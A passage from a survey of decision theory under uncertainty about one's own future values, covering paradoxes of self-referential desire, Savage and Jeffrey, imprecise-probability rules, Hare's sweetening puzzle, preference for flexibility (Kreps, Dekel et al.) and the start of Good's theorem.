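Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, suggests that the contradiction arises because the theory treats every desire as either fully satisfied or fully frustrated. In his example, a person's ordinary desires contribute −6, and he also wants to be badly off with intensity 10. His total is 4 if his welfare is negative but drops to −16 once his welfare reaches zero, so the total never equals his welfare.

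Skow lets the satisfaction of a desire vary continuously from −1, for complete frustration, to 1. In his simplest version, the desire to be badly off is fully satisfied at the lowest possible level of welfare and fully frustrated at the highest, with a straight line in between. If those levels are −20 and 20, then at welfare W the desire is satisfied to degree −W/20, so:

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20) = −6 − 0.5W

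The solution is W = −4. At that value, the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2 and contributes 2, which gives −6 + 2 = −4. This is the earlier equation with b = −6 and k = −0.5.

The solution does not require a straight line, or even a highest and lowest level. As welfare rises, the total from all his desires falls or stays the same, so if that total changes continuously, it must equal his welfare at some level. But Skow has to deny that anyone can have a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, which is fully satisfied when welfare is negative and otherwise not satisfied at all. He doubts that people can tell by reflection whether their desires are like that. This seems plausible, since a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours may not know how far a time of 3:01 would satisfy her.

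Continuity guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. Skow discusses someone whose only intrinsic desire is to be well off. On the original theory, he could consistently be well off, because his desire would then be satisfied, or badly off, because it would then be frustrated. Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well off he is. Letting satisfaction vary linearly with welfare need not help. If this desire is the only thing that can contribute to his welfare, his highest possible level of welfare equals the intensity of the desire, and the equation reduces to W = W, which every level up to that maximum satisfies.

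### Ranking outcomes in levels

An agent can avoid circles by defining her utility functions in levels. First she defines u1 and u2 over Go and Stay. Then she forms outcomes such as "abroad with u1" and defines new functions over those. She can repeat this step with the new functions if she needs to. The outcomes that a function evaluates can include only functions from lower levels.

This achieves much of what redescribing outcomes was meant to. To put a value on being at home and wishing she had gone, the agent needed u1 to rank Go and Stay, but she did not need it to evaluate outcomes that included u1.

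It would not be enough merely to forbid a function from mentioning itself, as another of Bradley's examples shows. Someone lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants his life not to go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he wants it to have gone well on Tuesday. If Tuesday goes well, so does Wednesday, because he gets his Wednesday wish. But then he does not get his Tuesday wish, so Tuesday does not go well. If Tuesday does not go well, neither does Wednesday, so he gets his Tuesday wish and Tuesday goes well after all. Neither desire is about itself, but each depends on the other. An agent who wants her later self to be content, and whose later self will want to have honoured her earlier wishes, has values that depend on each other in the same way, though they need not conflict. Levels exclude all such pairs, because each desire would have to be on a higher level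 than the other. (Skow's method would allow this pair and put both days at zero.)

An agent who uses levels loses the ability to care about her values as a whole. Bradley considers a theory on which only first-order desires, those not about other desires, affect welfare. He objects that a smoker who wants to lose her desire to smoke is better off if she succeeds. An agent who uses levels can include that wish by placing it one level above the desire to smoke, but she has no level for the wish that most of her desires, including this wish itself, be satisfied.

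The Dominance objection can also return. She might be unsure which of two functions she will have over the refined outcomes, and those functions might treat risk differently. Averaging their values for whole acts could then violate Dominance, just as averaging u1 and u2 did for the posting abroad. If she responds by adding the new functions to the outcomes, she needs a third level, and nothing guarantees that she can stop there.

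### Type spaces

Economists have shown that a construction in levels can sometimes be completed. *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities* (Epstein and Wang, 1996) begins with two players, each unsure about the facts of the game and the other's preferences. The second player's preferences depend partly on what she thinks about the first player's, so a full description of either player's uncertainty seems to go on forever.

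They then adapt the problem to one person who is uncertain about her own preferences. She does not know the facts, or how she feels about that uncertainty, or how she feels about those feelings. A type is a complete description of her in this respect. The question is whether there is a set of types T that satisfies

T ≅ P(Ω × T),

where Ω is the set of possible facts, P(Ω × T) is the set of preferences over acts whose results depend on the facts and on her type, and ≅ means that the two sides correspond one to one. The set T appears on both sides, so this is the same circle as before. If P included every possible preference ordering, Cantor's argument would show that no such T exists.

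Epstein and Wang include only "regular" preferences. For these, every act is as good as some sure outcome, and if one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is at least as good overall. Two technical conditions ensure that acts with finitely many possible results can approximate other acts as closely as required. A regular preference is then completely determined by how it ranks certain simple acts. Similarly, a continuous function on the real numbers is completely determined by its values at fractions, so there are only as many continuous functions as real numbers, although there are more functions in total.

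With this restriction, an ordinary infinite sequence of levels is enough to construct T. Some such restriction seems important. Epstein and Wang point to other models, which represent knowledge as a set of possible states, where a complete description generally requires going beyond such a sequence. Their own class is still large and includes expected utility maximizers and many people who do not maximize expected utility. It also allows an agent to know something without knowing that she knows it, although one can add this self-knowledge as a further condition.

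But the construction does not fully fit the agent with the job offer, because its outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and all types prefer higher numbers. It therefore represents someone who is unsure how she feels about uncertain prospects, whereas u1 and u2 disagree about living abroad itself. We could treat living abroad as an act whose outcome is how satisfied she will be, but this assumes that all her possible selves ultimately want satisfaction, which is very close to the theory Pettigrew called the Unchanging Utility Solution.

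Any restriction also implies that nobody can have certain valuations, and this can be hard to believe. Skow considers the similar claim that nobody can want to be badly off in circumstances where that would lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone wants to be badly off with intensity 10, but is eating peanuts that he wants with intensity 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, so he is not badly off and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens. Once it falls below 10, wanting to be badly off would lead to a contradiction, so the claim implies that he loses that desire at that moment, even though he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

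### Savage's impossible acts

Even if the agent has a consistent set of outcomes under either approach, Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, raises a further problem. It requires her to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, so every outcome must be combinable with every state. Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

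The job abroad example has two refined states, one in which the agent will have u1 and one in which she will have u2, and four refined outcomes: abroad with u1, abroad with u2, home with u1 and home with u2. Savage's theorem therefore requires preferences over 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only four of these are possible, because the others give her an outcome with u1 in a state where she has u2, or the reverse. The impossible acts include all the constant acts, which give the same outcome in both states and which Savage uses to include sure outcomes in her preferences. Similarly, "being a parent, valued as a parent values it" cannot occur in a state where one is childless and has other values.

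The theorem was demanding even for simpler outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, observes that such theories may require gambles that are causally impossible, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. People can perhaps imagine being offered this gamble, since heads is compatible with fine weather, but nobody can imagine having u1 in a state where she has u2 instead.

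Leaving her values out of the states would not solve the problem. If an act's outcome includes her utility function, but the state does not determine which function she will have, then the same act could have different outcomes in the same state, so it would no longer be a function from states to outcomes.

She could define each state by the values that each choice would give her. The encyclopedia describes a similar approach for a smoker whose choice affects how long she lives, with states that describe how her body would react to smoking. States defined this way are independent of the choice, but Savage's theory still requires impossible acts. In a state where moving abroad would give the agent u2, for example, it requires an act that takes her abroad and gives her u1.

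James Dreier has argued that preferences over nonsensical acts are not such an important issue. Someone who treats Savage's acts only as a measuring device might agree. But the theorem is supposed to show that a rational person's preferences reveal her probabilities and utilities, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to prefer one contradiction to another. Savage's axioms are also plausible only if an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, and adding such details worsens the problem by making more of the required combinations impossible.

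### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that has no separate categories of act, state and outcome. It assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the weighted average that Lewis's proof relied on:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p), summing over the ways pᵢ in which p could be true.

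"I live abroad" is true whether she lives abroad with u1 or with u2. With the original numbers, its desirability is 6, the same as under fine-graining.

In the version that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized, we can divide every proposition further. In Broome's example, the desirability of a refreshing swim with friends depends on whether the swimmer might get cramp, and the desirability of swimming with cramp depends on whether he might drown. The theory therefore does not need a list of ultimate outcomes with utilities of their own, which the agent would have to complete before describing her values. "I live abroad and have u1" is one more proposition. The theory also does not need the impossible acts, because the agent's preferences cover only propositions that she considers possible.

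However, the equation x = b + kx still has no solution in Jeffrey's theory when k is 1 and b is 4. An agent with this rule might be unsure how desirable she finds living abroad and expect its desirability to be 5. Its desirability for her is then 4 + 5 = 9, which is consistent, but only because she has misjudged herself. If she found out that it was 9, it would become 13, so she can be uncertain about a value that depends on itself in this way but can never know it.

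The theory also gives up much of what made Savage's result attractive. Even if an agent's preferences satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, they may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. So her preferences might not show whether she thinks u1 is more likely than u2. James Joyce thinks this is right, since beliefs are more than a pattern in someone's preferences. He points out that adding conditions on which propositions she considers more likely can recover unique probabilities. The lack of uniqueness matters less to the agent, who has other evidence about what her probabilities are, than to an economist observing her.

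Another objection comes from causal decision theory and matters when choices are evidence about values. Suppose restless people are more likely to move abroad and more likely to end up with u1, but moving has no effect on anyone's values. The agent does not know whether she is restless. The probability of u1 is 0.8 given that she goes and 0.3 given that she stays, so by Jeffrey's formula going is worth 8 and staying 5.4. Causal decision theory instead uses her overall probability for u1. If that is 0.45, going is worth only 4.5 and staying 5.1. If she followed Jeffrey's formula, she would move partly because moving would be good news about her character.

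Broome accepts that such objections may succeed against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but argues that they do not undermine it as a theory of valuation. If he is right, the agent can use the theory to work out how desirable it would be to live abroad with u1, without first defining u1 over a complete list of outcomes. To decide whether to go, she should then use the probability that going would give her u1, which may differ from the proportion of emigrants who have it.

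## Choosing without probabilities for one's future values

An agent may have no idea how likely going abroad is to give her u1, because the emigrants she has asked are too few or too unlike her to support an estimate. She may also suspect that in five years she will want things she cannot yet imagine. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, describes a growing field of research on "deep" or "severe" uncertainty, which drops the usual assumptions that an agent has definite probabilities and a complete list of possibilities. An agent who lacks only the probabilities can still compare her options by each utility function in turn. If her list of possible utility functions is incomplete, she cannot compare her options by the ones it omits.

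### A range of probabilities

Suppose the agent's evidence shows only that the probability of u1, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Going is worth 10p and staying is worth 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p, so going is better only if p is above 0.5. At 0.3, going is worth 3 and staying 5.4, while at 0.7, going is worth 7 and staying 4.6. Theorists call probabilities imprecise when a range represents the agent's opinion. A lenient rule then permits both acts and a strict one permits neither, as with Moss's demand for knowledge.

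She could treat u1 and u2 as equally likely because she has no reason to favour either. Both acts are then worth 5. But this depends on how she lists the functions. Suppose she notices that she might dislike life abroad either because she misses her friends or because she misses her language, and counts these as two functions with the same numbers as u2. If she gives all three functions the same probability, the probability of u1 falls to 1/3 and staying comes out ahead by about 5.3 to 3.3, even though she has learned nothing about herself.

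A more cautious rule judges each act by its lowest expected utility in the range. That is 3 for going and 4.6 for staying, so she stays. The rule can give odd results because the lowest values for different acts may occur at different probabilities. If the range ran from 0.48 to 0.7, the lowest values would be 4.8 for going and 4.6 for staying, so she would go, although staying is better at 0.48.

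### Worst cases and regrets

If her evidence rules out no probability, the cautious rule becomes maximin, which chooses the act with the best worst case. Going could be worth 0 and staying is worth at least 4, so she stays. She would stay even if going were worth 1,000 by u1, because maximin compares only the worst cases.

Strictly applied, maximin makes a stranger recommendation, that she roll a die and go only on a six. This gamble is worth 5 by u1 (one sixth of 10 plus five sixths of 4) and also 5 by u2, so its worst value across the two functions is higher than that of staying. But if she rolls a six, she will go, and her life might then be worth 0 to her. So the gamble is attractive only if maximin applies to her prospects before the roll, and not to how her life might turn out.

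Minimax regret compares each act with the best she could have done, judged by the utility function she turns out to have. The difference is her regret. She could have a regret of 6 if she goes and acquires u2, or if she stays and acquires u1, so the rule gives a tie.

An option that she would reject can break the tie. Suppose the employer also offers a post in a remote region, worth 12 by u1 and −5 by u2. The greatest regret is 11 for the remote post and still 6 for going, but it rises from 6 to 8 for staying, because by u1 she could now have had 12. She should therefore go, even though the new offer doesn't change what her life would be like in either of the other places.

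None of these rules avoids the need for a common scale, although they need different parts of it. Maximin has to know whether 0 by u2 is worse than 4 by u1, so it compares levels. Minimax regret compares differences, so the zero of each function does not matter but the unit does. The cautious rule for a range of probabilities relies on both. We can see this by adding 5 to every number under u2, or by tripling them:

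| Rule | Original numbers | u2 plus 5 | u2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Stay | Go | Stay |
| Minimax regret | Tie | Tie | Stay |
| Lowest expected utility, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Stay | Go | Stay |
| Unanimity | Silent | Silent | Silent |

With u2 tripled, going is better only if p is above 0.75, so staying is better throughout the range. An agent who can establish the scale may therefore not need a precise probability. If she knows neither the scale nor the probability, only Unanimity is safe, and it does not settle this choice.

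### Preferring only what every function prefers

A more radical proposal than Unanimity is that the agent should have only the preferences that every utility function shares. The whole set of functions, here u1 and u2, then represents her values. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody finds versions of this view in the work of I. J. Good, Isaac Levi, Amartya Sen and several economists. The set usually contains every utility function that fits the agent's existing preferences, so it can be very large.

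Lacking a preference between Go and Stay is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to staying would make her prefer it. But the pay rise that increases the value of staying to 5 by u1 and 7 by u2 doesn't make her prefer staying, because u1 still ranks going higher. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes this attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening and says that it may feel like "tortured ambivalence". The attitude violates the Completeness axiom, but Doody notes that decision theorists have often assumed Completeness for mathematical convenience without defending it as a requirement of rationality.

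*Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* says that people may lack determinate preferences as well as introspective access to them. A set of utility functions describes such people well, but it less naturally describes someone who will definitely have either u1 or u2 and just doesn't know which. She may still adopt the proposal as a policy because she has no acceptable way to weigh one function against the other.

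She then needs a rule for choosing when she has no preference. Suppose she could also take a short secondment abroad, worth 6.5 by u1 and 2.5 by u2. One rule excludes an option only if both functions rank the same alternative above it. This rule permits the secondment, because neither going for good nor staying beats it by both functions. A stricter rule permits only options that at least one function ranks first. It excludes the secondment, because u1 ranks going first and u2 ranks staying first. One argument for the stricter rule is that tossing a coin between going and staying is worth 7 by u1 and 3 by u2, so both functions rank the coin toss above the secondment.

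She can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose she has accepted the pay rise at home. She has no preference between that and going, so she may switch to going. She also has no preference between going and staying without the rise, so she may then switch to that. She has now given up the rise for nothing and is worse off by both functions. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between holidays to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He concludes that the relationship between what an agent prefers and what she may rationally do is subtler than people usually assume. Here, she could refuse the second switch because she remembers what she gave up, although her preferences between those two options don't require her to.

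### Hare's sweetening case

Caspar Hare devised a puzzle in which Unanimity supports a preference that nothing in the individual outcomes seems to support. Someone has tossed a fair coin and placed two prizes, A and B, in two closed boxes. If the coin landed heads, A is in the left box and B in the right; if tails, the reverse. In Doody's version, the prizes are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and one box also contains $20.

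Suppose u1 assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, u2 assigns 0 to A and 10 to B, and both assign 1 to a bonus in the left box.

| | Heads | Tails | Whole act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box, by u1 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Right box, by u1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Left box, by u2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Right box, by u2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both functions rank the left box higher, so the agent should prefer it. But if the coin landed heads, u1 ranks the prize on the left higher and u2 ranks the one on the right higher. If it landed tails, both rankings are reversed. So she knows that if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, whatever she found.

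Doody shows that the puzzle brings Dominance and three other principles into conflict:

- Neutrality: she should be indifferent between two options that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.
- Sensitivity to Sweetening: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she should prefer X to Z.
- Never Worse: if there is no state in which she prefers X's outcome to Y's, rationality does not require her to prefer X to Y.

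By Neutrality, she should be indifferent between the left box without its bonus and the right box. By Dominance, she should prefer the left box with the bonus to the left box without it. Sensitivity to Sweetening then requires her to prefer the left box with the bonus to the right box, but by Never Worse, she need not have this preference.

Doody thinks that the main dispute is between Neutrality and Never Worse, and that the best reason to accept either is a reason to reject the other. If only the prizes and their probabilities matter, it makes no difference which prize goes with heads. But the pairing does matter if the choice turns on how the options actually compare, because it affects what the chooser can know about that comparison.

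### The case for the left box

Hare favours the left box. As Doody reports his argument, any reason the chooser has for taking the right box is equally a reason for taking the left, which also has the bonus. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening (2017)* likewise argues for comparing gambles by their chances of better outcomes, even when some outcomes are not comparable.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Doody places on the same side, asks which option is better rather than which one an agent should prefer. He rejects the general idea that any relation that holds between two options in every state must also hold between them overall. As a counterexample, a bet on heads and a bet on tails for the same dollar are equally good, even though their outcomes are unequal however the coin lands.

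Rabinowicz's positive argument needs only rankings. Suppose someone ranks the prizes in the order A with the bonus, A, B with the bonus, B. On heads, the left box holds her first-ranked prize and the right box her last. On tails, the right box holds her second-ranked prize and the left box her third. The difference in value between first and last includes the difference between second and third, so it is larger whatever numbers we assign. Since heads and tails are equally likely, she should prefer the left box, and so should anyone with a complete ranking that puts each prize with the bonus above the same prize without it. Rabinowicz thinks that someone with an incomplete ranking should too, if she could reasonably complete it in any of these ways.

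This makes the verdict fairly robust. If u1 and u2 both had the risk function R(p) = p², the left box would be worth 3.5 according to each, and the right box 2.5. The verdict depends more on the odds. The left box is better according to u1 only if the chance of heads is above 0.45, and according to u2 only if it is below 0.55. Critics of Hare object that the case for the bonus disappears when the odds are uneven. Rabinowicz replies that it should disappear, unless the difference is small.

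He admits one exception that he cannot resolve. A son might think it wrong to rank his mother's painful death above or below his father's, and also wrong to be indifferent between them. If no complete ranking is permissible, the argument about filling gaps does not apply. The agent with the job offer does not have this problem, because u1 and u2 are both complete rankings and she expects to have one of them.

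### Deferring to what one would prefer with full information

Supporters of Never Worse include Miriam Schoenfield and, in joint work, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, who all defend closely related principles. Schoenfield, quoted by Doody, worries that their opponents impose "requirements that transcend what we actually care about". The agent wants a good prize, and she knows that the left box will not give her a prize she prefers.

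A related argument is that she may adopt the attitude she would have if she knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people cannot always defer to their informed selves. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. With full information she would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting. But she doesn't know which bet that is, and at poor odds she should not bet.

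They also deny that concern for final outcomes supports Never Worse. In their example, a person is torn between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. A coin toss determines which career each of two options leads to, and one option adds $1 to the salary in either career. Both options offer the same chance of fulfilment, but the one with the extra $1 offers more money on average. So what she cares about in the outcomes favours that option, even though she has no overall preference between the careers.

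Another of their examples compares a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday with a gamble that gives an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the first package and either outcome of the gamble. But the gamble yields $150,000 and 30 days on average, so anyone who values both money and holidays linearly should prefer the first package.

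Francis and Gustafsson then argue for Neutrality without assuming it for prizes that are hard to compare. They start with an apple, an orange and poison. An apple is better than poison in every respect, so in a gamble between them it should not matter which side of the coin gives the apple. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now take three equally likely states and exchange the outcomes step by step:

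| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each step swaps a fruit with the poison, so the agent should be indifferent at every step, and therefore indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both of those gambles give poison in State 3. If separability holds, we can ignore any state in which two gambles agree, so she should also be indifferent to swapping the apple and the orange. Followers of Buchak reject separability, although their theory also favours the left box.

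The argument from full information has a simpler reply when the agent does not know her future values. Learning how the coin landed would not fully inform her, because if she also learned that she would have u1, she would prefer one prize by a wide margin. Splitting the states by her future utility function gives four cases. The left box is better by 11 in two and worse by 9 in the other two, so Never Worse does not apply. The principle is much more plausible for someone who is torn now and would still be torn after learning everything.

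However, her case for the left box assumes that the coin toss is independent of her future values. That is reasonable for a coin but not for every event, such as the success or failure of her new employer. Suppose the probability of u1 is 0.4 if the event corresponding to heads occurs and 0.6 if it does not. The left box is then worth 5 and the right box 6. In general, the right box is better if u1 is less likely on heads than on tails by more than ten percentage points. Both functions still rank the left box higher when she considers them separately at even odds, so an agent should not rely on Unanimity unless she can rule out a link between the event and her future values.

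### Values the agent cannot list

All these rules require a list of possible utility functions. But someone who moves abroad may come to care about something she has never thought of. Bykvist discusses "awareness of unawareness", in which an agent knows that her picture of the possible outcomes has significant blind spots. For example, she might expect a scientific breakthrough that she lacks the concepts to describe. He suggests we can read Paul's examples as cases of growing awareness, in which the agent expects her choice to fill in the blind spots.

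Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson develop this reading of transformative choice. On their account, the agent knows neither what the possible outcomes are nor which of them will come about. They argue that principles of rational choice can be extended to someone who expects her awareness to grow.

We can represent such an agent by adding a catch-all to her list, "my utility function will be one I have not thought of". Suppose she gives u1 a probability of 0.5, u2 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2. If the unknown function assigns x to going and y to staying, going is worth 5 + 0.2x and staying 3.8 + 0.2y. She should go unless y is more than 6 higher than x. She may be able to judge whether such a large difference is likely without knowing what would cause it. But if she raises the catch-all to 0.6 and reduces the others in proportion, a difference of just over 1 is enough to reverse the choice.

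Emigrants can help her estimate the catch-all's probability. She can ask how many of them came to want things they had not thought of before they moved, which they can tell her even if they cannot explain those things to her.

Bykvist's own response to Paul makes the missing possibilities seem less of a problem. Like Pettigrew, he argues that the agent needs only probabilities for how much she will like or dislike an experience, not knowledge of what it will feel like. Those probabilities are enough for the single choice between going and staying, since she can list possible values of x and y without describing the utility function behind them. But she still needs evidence for the probabilities, and there may be hardly any for a life that few people like her have led.

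She also needs to know how to revise her opinions when she thinks of a new possibility. A conservative rule would keep the ratios between her old probabilities the same. If she started with 0.6 for u1 and 0.4 for u2, and then thought of a function u3 and gave it 0.2, the old figures would drop to 0.48 and 0.32. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this, because thinking of u3 may affect how likely the others seem relative to each other. If u3 involves a love of the local theatre, thinking of it may make her realize how many things abroad she could enjoy, and so make u1 seem more likely relative to u2.

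The Reflection Principle, which Effie satisfied when she considered joining the army, suggests a constraint that does not require the agent to foresee the new possibilities. If she now values going abroad at 6 but expects to value it at 5 on average once she understands life there better, she should lower her present value to 5.

Planning is harder than evaluating a single choice because a plan must specify what she will do in each situation that might arise, such as renewing her contract if she has u1 and returning if she has u2. She cannot include a separate instruction for a desire she cannot describe. The most she can do is plan to think again if she finds that she wants something unexpected, which is useful only if she can still change course then.

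## Keeping options open until one's values are known

An agent who can wait until she knows what she wants may do better than one who has to commit herself today. For the job abroad, we can calculate how much better. With the original numbers and a probability of 0.6 for u1, she should go if she has to commit herself now, which is worth 6. If the employer lets her wait until she knows her utility function, she will go if it is u1 and get 10, and stay if it is u2 and get 6:

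0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

She should therefore wait unless the delay itself would reduce her utility by more than 2.4. The employer might also withdraw the offer while she waits. If the probability of this is w, the expected utility of waiting falls to 8.4 − 3.6w, so she should still wait unless w is more than 2/3.

With these utilities, the advantage of waiting is six times the probability of the less likely utility function. If her evidence shows only that the probability of u1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, the advantage is at least 1.8, even though she cannot tell which act would be better now.

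If she gives up nothing by waiting, she needs neither probabilities nor a common scale to justify it, because neither utility function ranks a commitment above waiting. Waiting leads to 10 under u1, the same as going and more than staying, and to 6 under u2, the same as staying and more than going. The scale matters only when she has to decide how much to give up for the delay. If we triple u2, for example, waiting is worth 3.6.

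### Plans that allow for a change of mind

Many choices can be reversed, but at a cost. Witsenhausen's *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (1974) discusses long-range planning, such as US energy policy. People cared much more about the environment in 1973 than in 1953, and planners in 1953 could not have been certain how far opinion would move. Witsenhausen suspects that planners usually treat their current preferences as permanent, then do the same with their new preferences at the next review. This spares them from forecasting opinion, but it can lead to early commitments that are costly to reverse. He thinks a planner may well prefer a plan that is worse by present preferences but easier to adjust.

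Suppose an agent has utility function u1 today, with a 0.4 chance of changing to u2. A permanent contract abroad is worth 10 by u1 and 0 by u2. A contract that lets her return has a lower salary and is worth 9 by u1. If her function changes to u2 and she returns, life at home will be worth 5 by u2, instead of the 6 it would have been worth if she had kept her old position. The permanent contract is better by her present preferences. But if we evaluate each outcome by the function she will then have, the permanent contract has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the contract that lets her return has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4.

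That calculation defers to her later values. Under the corresponding rule for planners, which Witsenhausen calls the hindsight criterion, they choose the policy with the highest expected value by the preferences of the final period. He says this makes sense if planners are trying to do the right thing and learn more about it over time. He considers that assumption optimistic, and expects historians to accept it at best as "a slight trend under vast fluctuations".

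### Kreps's theorem

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had already treated flexibility formally in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), which considered preferences over the sets of options that a present choice leaves open. Economists now often call such a set a menu. In the case of the job abroad, the menu {Go} is worth 6, {Stay} 4.8 and {Go, Stay} 8.4. An agent who was sure of her future tastes would value a menu only for its best option, so she would gain nothing from having both Go and Stay rather than only the one she will prefer.

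Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, reasoned in the other direction, from an agent's ranking of menus to her possible tastes. His theorem assumes a finite number of options and a complete and transitive ranking of menus. It has two substantive axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not improve that one either.

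For example, if Vienna adds nothing to a menu that offers only Lisbon, it also adds nothing to a menu that offers Lisbon and Oslo. A ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if some set of tastes s, each with a utility function U(b, s) over options b, represents it as:

V(A) = Σ max U(b, s), summing over all tastes s, with the maximum taken over the options b on menu A.

U already includes the probabilities. In the running example, 0.6 × u1 is 6 for Go and 2.4 for Stay, while 0.4 × u2 is 0 for Go and 2.4 for Stay. Go is best under u1 and Stay is best under u2, so the best options on the full menu contribute 6 + 2.4 = 8.4.

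We can prove that such tastes exist by constructing them from the ranking:

1. Take any menu A and add every option that would not improve it. By the second axiom, adding them all together does not improve it either. Call the result the closure of A.
2. For each closure C, invent a taste that assigns 0 to the options in C and 1 to all others. By this taste, a menu's best option is worth 0 if the menu lies wholly within C, and 1 otherwise.
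3. Give each taste a weight. A menu falls short of the maximum total by the weights of the tastes that assign 0 to everything on it.
4. Working down from the best menus, choose the weights so that equally good menus fall short by the same amount and each worse menu falls short by much more. This is always possible, because any closure that contains a smaller one is strictly better than it.

For Go and Stay, the construction gives one taste that favours Go, one that favours Stay, and one that assigns 0 to both. Any positive weights work, such as 2 and 1, as long as the taste for Go has the larger weight.

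The theorem shows only that the agent ranks menus as if she expected to learn her taste before choosing, not that she might really have the tastes we invented. Someone with settled tastes who enjoys having a choice could satisfy both axioms. Indecision could also produce this behaviour. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open."

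### Recovering the possible tastes

Even if uncertainty about her tastes does explain the agent's ranking, the ranking may not show which tastes she has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three options, which we can take to be cities. The agent always prefers a menu with more cities on it. Two different sets of tastes fit this ranking:

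| | s1 | s2 | s3 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Oslo | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Vienna | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the tastes s1 to s3, a menu of one city is worth 4, a menu of two is worth 5 and the full menu is worth 6. With t1 to t3, these menus are worth 3, 5 and 6. The two sets have no taste in common, since every s gives two cities the same utility and no t does.

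Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers Lisbon or a coin toss between Oslo and Vienna, and we add a coin toss between Lisbon and Oslo. With s1 to s3, the new gamble is never better than the best option already on the menu, so the menu is worth 5 with or without it. But with t2, the new gamble is worth 1.5 and the other two options are worth 1 each, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. Whether she prefers the larger menu therefore rules out one of the two explanations.

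They prove that this works generally. The agent's ranking of menus must be complete, transitive and continuous, she must not be indifferent between all menus, and she must not care whether she may also randomize among the options on a menu. These conditions guarantee that some set of possible tastes, each satisfying the expected utility axioms, represents her ranking. If the set is finite, it is unique, because expected utility tastes have straight indifference curves. For any taste that one proposed set includes and another omits, we can then construct two menus whose best options differ in value only according to that taste. If the taste matters to the agent, she will prefer one menu to the other in at least one such pair, but the set that omits it implies that she is indifferent in every such pair.

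The method of Dekel and colleagues uses only expected utility tastes. They point out that it can therefore represent someone as unsure between several such tastes when she is certain to have a single taste that violates the expected utility axioms. A person with the risk function R(p) = p² has a taste that violates them. So the set of tastes the method recovers is not always a list of what a person thinks she may want.

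The method also does not determine the probabilities of the tastes, as is usual when utility varies with the state. To identify them, Dekel and colleagues suggest finding something, such as money, that the agent will value equally whatever her taste turns out to be. Suppose a pay rise is worth 1 under both u1 and u2. If it comes only with the job abroad, she will receive it only if she has u1. So if she values this arrangement exactly as much as a 0.6 chance of receiving the rise wherever she lives, her probability for u1 is 0.6.

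Another remedy is to observe what she eventually chooses as well as how she ranks menus. Ahn and Sarver show that the two together identify both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities if she correctly anticipates her later choices. They also describe the case in which she completely overlooks a taste she later has. Observing both is useful to an economist with records of many choices, but the evidence from later choices comes too late to help an agent who will move abroad only once.

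### Good's theorem

The agent's gain of 2.4 from waiting is an instance of a general result, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

Schwarz sets out the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Let e be an answer the agent might receive, and let EU(a|e) be the expected utility of act a once she has received it.

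- Choosing now is worth the maximum over acts of Σ P(e) × EU(a|e).
- Choosing later is worth Σ P(e) × (the maximum over acts of EU(a|e)).

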